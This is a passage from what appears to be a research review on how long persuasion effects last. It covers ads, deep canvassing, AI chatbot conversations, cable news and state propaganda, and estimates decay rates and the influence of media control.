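Television and online news are closer to ordinary persuasion. In three survey experiments, people read or watched a partisan news item from Fox News or MSNBC, or an entertainment item, and answered the same questions again a week later. The first experiment, in 2017, was about legalising marijuana. People who had read the Fox article were 0.13 standard deviations more conservative on the issue than those who had read about grocery shopping, and two weeks later the gap was 0.21. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any stage.

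The other two experiments, in 2021, tested views on whether the government should break up large technology companies. People who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, on average, than those who watched a cooking video. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47 per cent of the original. The Fox clip moved people 0.31 in the opposite direction, and the 0.11 that remained a week later was not statistically significant. The shares that remained are close to Coppock's. The text versions had less consistent effects, as one grew over the week and another disappeared.

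The first experiment probably overstates how durable the effects are, because participants chose another article for themselves halfway through, and some chose the same outlet again. Dropout is a weakness of all three experiments. In the text experiment on technology companies, only 1,487 of 3,816 people returned for the second survey. Those who left did not differ noticeably between the groups, but people willing to answer a second survey may also pay more attention to what they read.

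The researchers also tested whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell. In the marijuana experiment, the confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about minus five times to nearly six times the effect of one. Each combination of articles had at most 148 readers. The researchers calculated that if the second article worked as well as the first, an adequate test would need more than 36,000 people with the same design, or about 12,000 with only three groups and a single outlet. They think the second article is likely to work less well, in which case the test would need more people.

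In some survey experiments, the effects do not last. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood surveyed people about climate change in four waves. Science reporting made their factual beliefs more accurate at first, but most of the gain had vanished by the later waves. Gains in factual accuracy on a disputed subject can therefore fade as quickly as changes in opinion.

Effects in surveys usually outlast those of campaign ads, possibly because survey participants have to pay attention, while viewers at home may barely notice an ad. The surveys also concerned policies, and few people meet a new argument about a flat tax in the following month, whereas a voter in a contested state may see dozens of other campaign ads a day. People who return for a second survey may also be unusually attentive. Estimates of television ads' lasting effects will probably be far off if they assume the same share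 persists as in surveys, and the reverse is also true.

The effects of news about events fade at different rates. Hill and colleagues cite research showing that reports of American deaths in the Iraq War reduced support for the war, an effect with a half-life of about 30 days, which they estimated from a graph. Most presidential campaign events, such as speeches and scandals, had slight or fleeting effects, while the effects of debates lasted throughout a ten-day study. Debates may have had longer effects because commentators spend days discussing who won, in which case the persistence was due more to continued coverage than to voters' memory of the debate.

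### Why effects fade

An effect may fade because people forget the message, because newer information displaces it, or because people return to a commitment, usually to a party, that the message had disturbed only briefly. All three produce a decline over time, so we can't tell from the decline alone which is responsible.

Whether a message still affects people after they forget it depends on how they form opinions. In what psychologists call memory-based processing, people who are asked for an opinion form one from whatever comes to mind, so a message has no effect once they can't recall it. In online processing (unrelated to the internet), people keep a running score of a candidate and adjust it whenever they hear something new, so the score can stay changed after they forget the message.

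Experiments by Milton Lodge and colleagues in the 1990s supported the idea of a running score. Participants read a list of positions held by fictitious candidates, then later recalled as many as they could and rated the candidates. The ratings reflected the whole list, not just the positions participants remembered, so forgetting a message need not undo its effect. But participants had read the whole list at one sitting, which rarely happens in a campaign. Mitchell repeated the experiment with a new position each week for several weeks, and reported in 2012 that the latest position overrode the earlier ones. Her participants had kept a running score but did not use it when they rated the candidates.

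Mitchell's result is the clearest evidence for displacement. Rival advertising, the most obvious source of newer information, does not explain the fading that Hill and colleagues measured, because they used the difference between the two candidates' ads. Any displacement there would have to come from other sources, such as the news, or from the candidate's own later ads.

The Perry experiment is evidence against the idea that voters keep a running score. If they had adjusted their view of the governor while watching, the change should have outlasted the commercial. Gerber and colleagues therefore concluded that the ads had brought certain considerations to mind, such as pride in Texas, or made them count for more, without changing anyone's beliefs. A commercial made of landscapes teaches viewers little, though, so an ad with new facts might have a longer-lasting effect. In the experiment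 with interest groups' ads, voters remembered a fact from one of the ads, yet no ad's effect on opinion lasted more than a day. Remembering a message's content is evidently not enough to make its effect last.

Effects also seem to last longer when people think more about a message. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested arguments about urban growth and found that most of the effect of strong arguments had gone 21 days later. Opinions stayed changed only among the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. In Hill and colleagues' presidential data, ads had a strong effect on less educated voters that soon faded, and a smaller but longer-lasting effect on voters with a middling education. Voters give less attention to lesser races, which could explain why effects fade faster there. But these kinds of people and elections also differ in other ways, which may account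 for the results.

Older laboratory studies made effects last longer by repeating the message, having people write down their reactions to it, or reminding them at the second interview that it had come from a credible source. A reminder can only work if people have retained something of the message, so this is evidence that part of the apparent loss of persuasion is a failure of recall. Hill and colleagues point out how heavy-handed these methods were, which shows how hard it is to produce lasting change in ordinary conditions.

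There is less direct evidence that effects fade because voters return to their party. Party affected votes almost as strongly in the lesser races of 2006 as in the presidential race of 2000, so party loyalty cannot easily explain why ads faded several times faster in 2006. It also fits poorly with the results for opinion articles, which on average kept about half of their effect for a month, even though Democrats and Republicans began more than a point apart on the flat tax. Loyalty may still pull voters back in a general election, where they choose between parties.

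In Ohio in 2016, the effect of early campaign contact faded, and new visits that autumn did not bring it back, so forgetting alone cannot explain the fading. Newer information or party loyalty could explain this, but the Ohio results cannot show which mattered more.

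## Adjusting for time: what remains after canvassing and AI conversations

People pay more attention to conversations than to advertisements, so the effects of conversations might last longer. One set of doorstep conversations changed attitudes for at least three months. AI conversations have larger immediate effects, but in the longest follow-up so far, only about a seventh of the effect remained.

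### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In deep canvassing, canvassers talk with voters for longer than usual, on the doorstep or by telephone, listening without judging and exchanging personal stories. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami. Miami-Dade County had banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations in December 2014. Two gay and transgender rights groups expected a backlash and sent volunteers and staff to voters' homes.

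The canvassers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different. They encouraged voters to use that experience to imagine what transgender people go through, and finally asked whether the exercise had changed their minds. The conversation took about ten minutes.

The researchers used the same disguised surveys and placebo visits as in their Working America studies. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters and randomly assigned the 1,825 who completed the first survey to a visit about transgender people or a placebo visit about recycling. In the two groups combined, 501 people came to the door. The researchers surveyed them again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

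The conversation raised voters' ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treatment group remained more accepting than the placebo group in every later survey.

The results for the anti-discrimination law are less clear. The treatment and placebo groups supported it equally in the first two surveys after the visit. Before the six-week survey, the researchers recorded their suspicion that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", and then added a definition to the question. With the definition, support in the treatment group was higher by 0.36 after six weeks and 0.30 after three months on a scale from −3 to 3, or 6 and 5 points out of 100. The three-month difference is significant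 only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

The researchers also showed both groups an ad attacking such laws. Support for the laws fell in both groups but had recovered by the three-month survey, while the effect of the conversation remained. This is unusually direct evidence that the effects of conversations last longer than those of ads, because it compares the two in the same people.

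The conversations took a lot of work. Canvassers met only 27 per cent of the people on their lists, even though everyone listed had already agreed to answer a survey. The average effect on everyone assigned to a visit was therefore about 10 × 0.27 = 2.7 points. The 56 canvassers spoke to about nine people each, and half of those conversations were about recycling.

A study this small can also overstate an effect. By Lehr's rule, two groups of 250 can reliably detect only differences of a quarter of a standard deviation or more, although the survey before the visits made this experiment more sensitive. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three larger experiments by the same researchers, with nearly 7,000 voters. In the first, on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only made arguments had no effect. Those who also exchanged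 stories without judging moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. That would be 2 points on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 25 points. Deep canvassing therefore appears to produce lasting but often small effects.

It is unclear how much the listening contributes. The Miami experiment did not vary it, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. It is also unknown whether the Miami effect lasted beyond the final survey. "We don't have data beyond three months," Broockman said in Inverse's *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*.

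### One week to two months after talking to an AI

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after their conversations about British policies. Among those who talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recontacted their American participants more than a month after the conversations about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The immediate effect had been only 2 to 4 points, so the researchers had little chance of detecting what was left by comparing the groups. Instead, they estimated how much of each person's change of mind had lasted:

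(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

Here t0, t1 and t2 are a person's preference before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up. The coefficient b1 is 1 if changes last completely and 0 if they vanish. The estimate was 0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that the 16 per cent who did not return had gone back to their original views.

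In simulations, this method detected lasting effects about twice as often as comparing groups did. But b1 includes every lasting change, even one that a participant would have made after a few minutes' thought without an AI. Comparing groups measures only the AI's effect and suggests that 26 per cent remained, though that figure is not distinguishable from zero.

The results for intended votes show how imprecise the group comparisons are. Immediately after the conversations, intended votes for Harris were 3.1 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the equivalent gain for Trump was 2.2 points. At the follow-up, the gains were 3.0 points for Harris and 0.04 for Trump. Most of that contrast is probably chance, since it seems unlikely that one effect lasted in full while the other disappeared. *AI chatbots can persuade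 voters*, a commentary on the study, treats the third of the initial shift that remained as an answer to critics who thought the first shifts were volatile. That is a fair reading of how long people's changes of mind lasted, but the evidence that the AI's own effect lasted is weaker.

Some effects fade much sooner. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people dislike the other party less after talking to an AI that plays one of its members. In May 2026, 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes, either with a "Republican" bot about environmental policy or with a bot that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Those who talked to the Republican bot then rated Republicans 9.75 points higher than the others did on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. A week later, 84 per cent of participants answered again, and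 the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant.

Many of these Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages a poor measure of change. When the researchers compared people's rank order instead, about 21 per cent of the effect remained after a week. When they pooled this experiment with an earlier one, the remaining warmth was concentrated among the more partisan half of participants, but their preplanned test did not confirm this pattern.

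The effect on conspiracy beliefs was much more durable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Their belief in it fell, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

The table lists the follow-ups in order of delay, including two that Hackenburg and colleagues carried out in 2026.

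| Study | What it measured | Delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 11%, or 21% by rank order |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with British policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | Over 1 month | 34%, or about 25% on stricter assumptions |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Undiminished |
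| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with British policies | Median of 10 months | 14% |

Chen and colleagues' chatbot is not in the table because it is more useful as a comparison. After five weeks it had no more effect than the three-minute video, so the effects of a conversation don't always last longer than those of a video that people watch attentively.

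### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their comparison of AI with human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect on agreement fell from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant.

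The AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans kept 5 per cent. These figures are evidence against the idea that AI persuasion fades faster than human persuasion, but they do not establish that it fades more slowly, because the interval for the humans extends to 1.9 points, or about a quarter of their original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people less time to think of objections, and opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

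Participants in the donation test received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversations and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence more on the day of the conversations. Even at the top of that interval, about two-thirds of the AI's lead had gone. Some people may still have thought well of the charity but given nothing because they felt they had already done their share.

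An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is still larger than the one-point change in a presidential candidate's rating that Coppock and colleagues measured immediately after a campaign ad, though opinions of policies are probably easier to change. But very few people have such conversations. If a campaign could hold them with the 1.2 per cent of voters who replied to Vector Political's texts, the average shift ten months later among everyone it texted would be 0.012 × 1.9, or about 0.02 points out of 100.

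The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the original experiments, but they reused the registered statistical models, which left them less freedom to search for a favourable result. The 1.9 points may not always come from a single conversation, since people had about four each on average, and some discussed the same policy in more than one experiment.

### Why one rate of decay does not fit

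If an effect fades at a constant rate, any single follow-up is enough to calculate its half-life:

half-life = 0.693 × t / ln(1 / share retained)

where t is the delay. With 40 per cent left after 30 days, roughly the British one-month result, the half-life is 0.693 × 30 / 0.916, or about 23 days. After ten months at that rate, only one ten-thousandth of the effect would be left, and 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9.

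If we calculate the half-life from the later result, with 14 per cent of the effect left after ten months, we get 0.693 × 304 / 1.966, or about 107 days. At that rate, 82 per cent should remain after one month, about twice the share that the 2025 experiments found.

Neither sampling error nor the spread in delays explains the gap. Even the lower end of the interval for the ten-month estimate, 0.4 points or 3 per cent of the original effect, implies that 71 per cent should remain after a month. If everyone had answered after five months, the shortest delay, the expected share remaining at one month would still be 68 per cent.

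The simplest account that fits both results is that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts. For example, if 14 per cent of the effect is permanent and the rest fades with a half-life of about 17 days, 40 per cent remains after a month. But the results are also compatible with the two curves that Hill and colleagues fitted to advertising, in which decay slows but never stops. The table shows the share that would remain under each curve if 40 per cent remained after 30 days.

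| Curve | After 1 week | After 10 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 81% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Square-root | 64% | 5% | 1% |
| Power | 57% | 22% | 17% |
| Fast fading with a permanent 14% | 79% | 14% | 14% |

The confidence interval at ten months runs from about 3 to 26 per cent of the original effect, so it rules out only the constant rate. The last three curves predict very different effects at two years, and only a later follow-up could distinguish between them. Until then, it is safer to say that a little of the effect lasts for most of a year than that any of it is permanent.

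The calculation also assumes that effects fade alike in the two sets of experiments. The 2025 follow-up covered a 2024 version of GPT-4o with a range of persuasive instructions, while the later experiments used newer models, a single instruction and longer conversations. If the later conversations had kept 82 per cent of their effect after a month, a single rate of fading would fit them. This remains possible because nobody measured the same people at one month and again at ten. Fast fading followed by slow fading is more likely, because Coppock, Ekins and Kirby saw that pattern with newspaper opinion articles.

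### Dropout and politeness

Nearly a third of the participants in the policy experiments did not return in 2026, and if people who had changed back were less likely to reply, the estimate of the remaining effect would be too high. Return rates were the same after AI and human conversations, and AI conversations still had a larger effect than human ones when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample and tested how far uneven dropout could have biased the result. These checks support the comparison between AI and humans more than they support the 1.9-point estimate. If the effect had disappeared among those who did not return, the average across all participants would be 1.9 × 0.69, or about 1.3 points.

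Politeness towards the researchers may also have inflated the first measurements, since participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness cannot easily explain effects that last for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have reflected a change of mind.

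Politeness would then explain part of the fast early fading, but probably not all of it. In the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaded participants more than human partners did, even though participants did not know which they were talking to and so had no obvious reason to be more polite to the AI.

This possibility also affects comparisons with deep canvassing. Broockman and Kalla first measured their effect three days after the visit, in a survey that participants did not connect with it, while the AI experiments measured theirs within minutes. The canvassing results may look steadier partly because the researchers missed any early peak. But the estimate of lasting change, which is the immediate effect multiplied by the share retained, is 1.9 points whether the lost points were forgotten or never sincere.

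### Facts, policies and feelings

The subject of a conversation seems to matter as much as the time since it took place. Democrats' gain in warmth towards Republicans had almost gone after a week, policy opinions kept about 40 per cent of their shift after a month, and corrected conspiracy beliefs had not moved back after two months. Beliefs about facts may last longer because people can remember why a claim is false, whereas their feelings about a rival party are provoked again every day.

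However, changes in factual beliefs do not always last, as Nyhan, Porter and Wood found with climate change. Climate change is constantly in the news and the parties disagree about it, while few people hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory. How long a change lasts may therefore depend more on what people hear afterwards than on whether the belief concerns a fact. Corrections may also last longer than deceptions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them, but the two-month result covers only people whom the AI talked out of one.

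The same explanation could account for the difference between the two thermometer results. Many voters in Miami had probably thought little about transgender people before the visit, and may have heard little about them in the next three months, whereas the Democrats already had firm opinions of Republicans. A human persuader would probably not have done much better with the Democrats. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment in which real conversations between Democrats and Republicans had lost their effect within three months.

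## Adjusting for opposition, repetition and control of the media

The effects of persuasion fade partly because people hear other messages afterwards. Opposing campaigns can leave public opinion where it started. But if people hear the same message every day for years with no reply from opponents, their opinions may move much further than experiments with a single message suggest.

### Receiving and accepting a message

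In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller modelled how people respond to opposing messages. A message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it:

probability of change = probability of receiving × probability of accepting once received

People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it, because they are better at recognising arguments that conflict with their own side. Suppose a message reaches 10 per cent of people who ignore politics, 50 per cent of occasional followers and 90 per cent of close followers, and 60, 40 and 10 per cent of those reached, respectively, accept it. It then changes the minds of 6 per cent of those who ignore politics, 20 per cent of occasional followers and 9 per cent of close followers.

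In the model, people answer pollsters based on whatever arguments they remember. Someone who has accepted arguments from both sides may answer either way, so two opposing campaigns can each persuade people without changing average opinion.

Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders in both parties supported the war, the best-informed people were the most likely to support it too. By 1970 the leaders had split, and being well informed went with stronger support among hawks and stronger opposition among doves. These comparisons between people in polls are weaker evidence than an experiment.

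The model allows another interpretation of the near-zero effects of campaign contact in American general elections. Both sides were campaigning hard during those experiments, so the results cannot show what would happen if one side stopped.

### How much an opponent cancels

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested opposing messages by having adults and students read arguments about limiting urban growth or about letting an extremist group hold a rally. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people read it, and opposing arguments changed its effect without eliminating it.

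*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) also varied the timing of the messages. Opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Suppose two opposing campaigns each reach 40 per cent of voters with a message that adds 5 points of vote share among those it reaches, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day. Each gains 0.40 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.8 points, so the net change is zero. The table shows the net change if one campaign doubles its budget, if its opponent has no access to voters, or if the two have equal budgets but advertise at different times. Assuming that the effect grows with the square root of spending, doubling the budget increases the effect by 41 per cent. The last row replaces the fixed 40 per cent retention with the square-root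 curve that Hill and colleagues fitted to presidential advertising.

| Situation | Campaign's gain (points) | Opponent's gain (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal campaigns | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Campaign spends twice as much | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Opponent has no access to voters | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal budgets, but the opponent advertises 14 days before the vote and the campaign 1 day before | 1.22 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

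On these assumptions, silencing an opponent helps more than twice as much as outspending one by two to one. Good timing helps about as much as silencing an opponent, but an opponent can copy it, so it rarely gives a dependable advantage. The evidence that persuasion moves whole populations therefore comes mostly from places where one side had a channel to itself, or nearly so, for a long time.

### Fox News

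Researchers cannot randomly assign a country's television for a decade, so they look for natural experiments, in which some places got a channel and others didn't, largely by chance. One began in October 1996 with the launch of Fox News, a conservative American channel. It had to negotiate with local cable companies one by one, so four years later some towns had it while neighbouring towns did not.

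DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News was available. As a check, they found that having the channel in 2000 did not predict changes in the vote between 1988 and 1996, before it existed. They estimate that Fox News brought the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election.

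Fox News seems to have changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel did not cover. The effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, probably because viewers kept watching, whereas the effect of an ad mostly disappears within weeks. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as we would expect if competing sources weaken a persuader's influence.

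These figures are uncertain. DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect in an earlier draft. Martin and Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) later found that nearly 40 per cent of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox News in 2000. If such errors were random, they would make the estimated effect too small, but better data reduced the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number in the local line-up instead of its availability. People watch lower-numbered channels more, and new channels often took whichever number was free when they joined. Being one standard deviation earlier in the line-up added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News viewing a week and raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among the people it induced to watch. In the 2008 election, John McCain's vote share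 was 0.27 points higher for every ten positions earlier that Fox News appeared, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news*.

Cable companies might have given Fox News a lower channel number where people already liked it. But satellite subscribers, who all see the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox News in places where the local cable company had given it a low number, so local taste is an unlikely explanation for the cable numbering.

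Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how watching changes their politics, and used it to simulate an America without Fox News. Removing the channel would have cut the Republican presidential vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience grew and its content moved to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects in the later years were larger than he and Martin had expected.

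The 6.34-point effect would make Fox News more influential than any campaign in this literature, but it was simulated, not observed directly. The data show the effect of watching a few extra minutes a week, and the model extrapolates from that to the hours that regular viewers watch. If the first minutes persuade more than later ones, the simulated effect is too large. MSNBC, the liberal rival, had an effect near zero, which suggests that a partisan channel does not automatically persuade, though the estimate is imprecise and the channel adopted its slant only around 2006.

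### Who decides the slant

An owner's ability to persuade through a channel depends partly on whether audiences would tolerate its slant. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. This suggests the channel gave up some of its audience, which might be because its owner wanted influence or misjudged the market. Earlier research on American newspapers, however, found that owners' politics explained little of the papers' slant.

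The same model implies that the channels' potential influence on elections would be substantially larger if fewer owners controlled them. When the channels have separate owners, a viewer who dislikes one can switch to another with a different slant. American regulators had a similar concern in 2010, when they let the cable company Comcast merge with NBC Universal, which produced MSNBC. They required Comcast to place independent news channels near its own in the line-up.

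### Broadcasting for and against governments

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the government's media faced opposition from NTV, the only national network independent of the government. About three-quarters of Russians could receive it, and its availability in a particular place depended largely on inherited transmitters. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places with and without NTV in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011). They found that it cut the government party's vote by 8.9 points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. These effects are much larger than the 2.2-point gain for the opposition in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, published two years before the article.

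NTV's effect is large partly because viewers elsewhere heard little criticism of the government. Such influence can also be insecure. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the network.

Germany offers a rare case in which control of a medium passed from a party's opponents to the party itself. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and four colleagues compared areas with better and worse radio reception. Until 1933, the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts. Radio then helped them in the last competitive election, that March, and later helped them recruit party members. But they gained control of the radio by taking office, so the broadcasts helped them consolidate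 power they had already begun to acquire by other means.

Once the dictatorship was in place, anti-Semitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and attacks on them where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, but reduced both where it had been weak.

In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM urged the Hutu majority to kill members of the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compares villages where hills blocked the signal with villages where they did not. It measures participation in the genocide by the number of people prosecuted in each village. About 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the total, took part because of the broadcasts. More than half of the additional militia violence came from people in neighbouring villages joining in.

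Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, because villages may have differed in how thoroughly they pursued the killers. The estimate implies that about nine-tenths of participation would have occurred without the station. RTLM had close ties to the governing elite, and soldiers, officials and militias were organising the killing on the ground. The same broadcasts might have led to far less violence without these conditions.

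The last case is Russian television in Ukraine, which Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018). Terrain and distance from transmitters determined which Ukrainian districts near the border could receive the Russian signal. In the 2014 elections, pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better where the signal reached. This was an average effect, and a survey showed that viewers who already leaned towards Russia moved further that way, while those with strong pro-Western views moved away from it.

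Zaller's model predicts much of this pattern because it assumes that people accept messages that fit what they already believe. But it also assumes that rejected messages have no effect, and the German and Ukrainian results suggest that some backfire. A persuader who knows only the average effect could therefore lose support by broadcasting to a region where the message backfires.

All these estimates depend on the assumption that, after adjusting for geography and earlier voting, places that received a signal would otherwise have behaved like those that did not. They also measure the effect on whole communities, where people talk to one another, so they are larger than the effect on an isolated viewer. And researchers study the stations that seemed to matter, whose broadcasts are a poor sample of all government propaganda.

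### Paying people to hear the other side

If years of one-sided news shape opinion, news from the other side should shift it back. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested this by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel to its left. The participants watched an average of about 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92 per cent were Republicans, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022).

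The researchers randomly assigned 304 of the 763 viewers to be paid $15 an hour to watch CNN, with regular quizzes to check that they had watched. These viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. That is about 25 hours over 30 days, or roughly $370 per person.

The paid viewers became more supportive of voting by post, less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to remove all police funding, and less positive about Donald Trump. Even committed partisans responded to a month of opposing news. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with the researchers, they attribute part of the effect to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Each network tends to report facts that help its own side and leave out those that do not, so viewers who switched channels learned things that Fox News had not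 reported.

Two months after the payments stopped, most of the viewers had given up CNN, and the changes in their opinions had disappeared. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have real power partly because their audiences do not want to watch the alternatives. If he is right, a persuader who wanted to end the channel's influence would have to keep paying its viewers to watch something else, and a month's viewing cost far more per person than any form of campaign contact considered so far.

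An earlier experiment in China, where the government censors the news, had more lasting effects. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did little, because nearly half of the students never used it and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to visit those sites, partly through quizzes on their contents. These students kept reading the sites after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, economic beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially and durably.

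Unlike the American viewers, who went back to Fox News, the Chinese students did not return to censored news. The students may have found the foreign sources more useful than they had expected, while Fox viewers already knew what CNN was and had decided against it. Age and the length and kind of encouragement may also matter.

Chen and Yang also found that students passed on only a little of what they learned. They concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet. In their account, censorship works more by leaving most people with no reason to look for uncensored information than by blocking determined readers.

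### AI on both sides

Campaigns that use the same AI system to argue opposite sides might cancel each other out, as equal advertising campaigns do. But the political experiments considered so far cannot show whether this happens, because each conversation had one persuader arguing for one side.

Researchers have put opposing AI systems before the same person mainly to test whether debate helps people find the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged disputed factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change more accurately than people who consulted a single adviser. An opposing AI can therefore undo some of a single persuader's effect, at least when there is a right answer. For policies and candidates, Chong and Druckman's results are the better guide, and they suggest that equally strong arguments cancel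 out if people hear them together.

People may rarely hear opposing AI systems together. A campaign can watch an opponent's television commercial and answer it, but it cannot read the private conversations an opponent's AI has with voters. Voters may also choose to talk only to the AI that represents their own side, much as Fox viewers chose their channel. Two equally good systems might then strengthen opinions on both sides and leave the average opinion unchanged.

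There is some evidence that AI systems meet the same resistance as other persuaders. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment in which 1,523 people each discussed roughly four topics with a model. They were less likely to move towards its position when it argued against their own party, though this finding is tentative because an earlier pilot study had suggested the opposite. Their trust in AI, familiarity with it and views on its neutrality made no detectable difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments of 2025 and 2026, AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

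### Unequal access to AI

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI, so that a campaign could defeat a rival that had a better case or more talented advocates. In their experiments, AI's lead over members of the public was 8.2 points out of 100, measured only among people who had a conversation. Suppose two campaigns each talked to 1.2 per cent of voters, the response rate that Vector Political reported for its texts, and one used AI while the other used ordinary volunteers. The campaign with AI would gain an advantage of 0.012 × 8.2, or about 0.1 points across all voters, before any fading. This assumes that the volunteers could hold as many conversations as the AI. In practice they could not, so the campaign with AI could also reach more voters.

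If every campaign has AI, it may be hard for any one of them to stay more persuasive than the others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, better instructions increased models' persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent, and training them specifically to persuade increased it by up to 51 per cent. A campaign can copy instructions for almost nothing, and the training worked even on a model small enough to run on a laptop. A campaign that knows how to train a model could still have an advantage.

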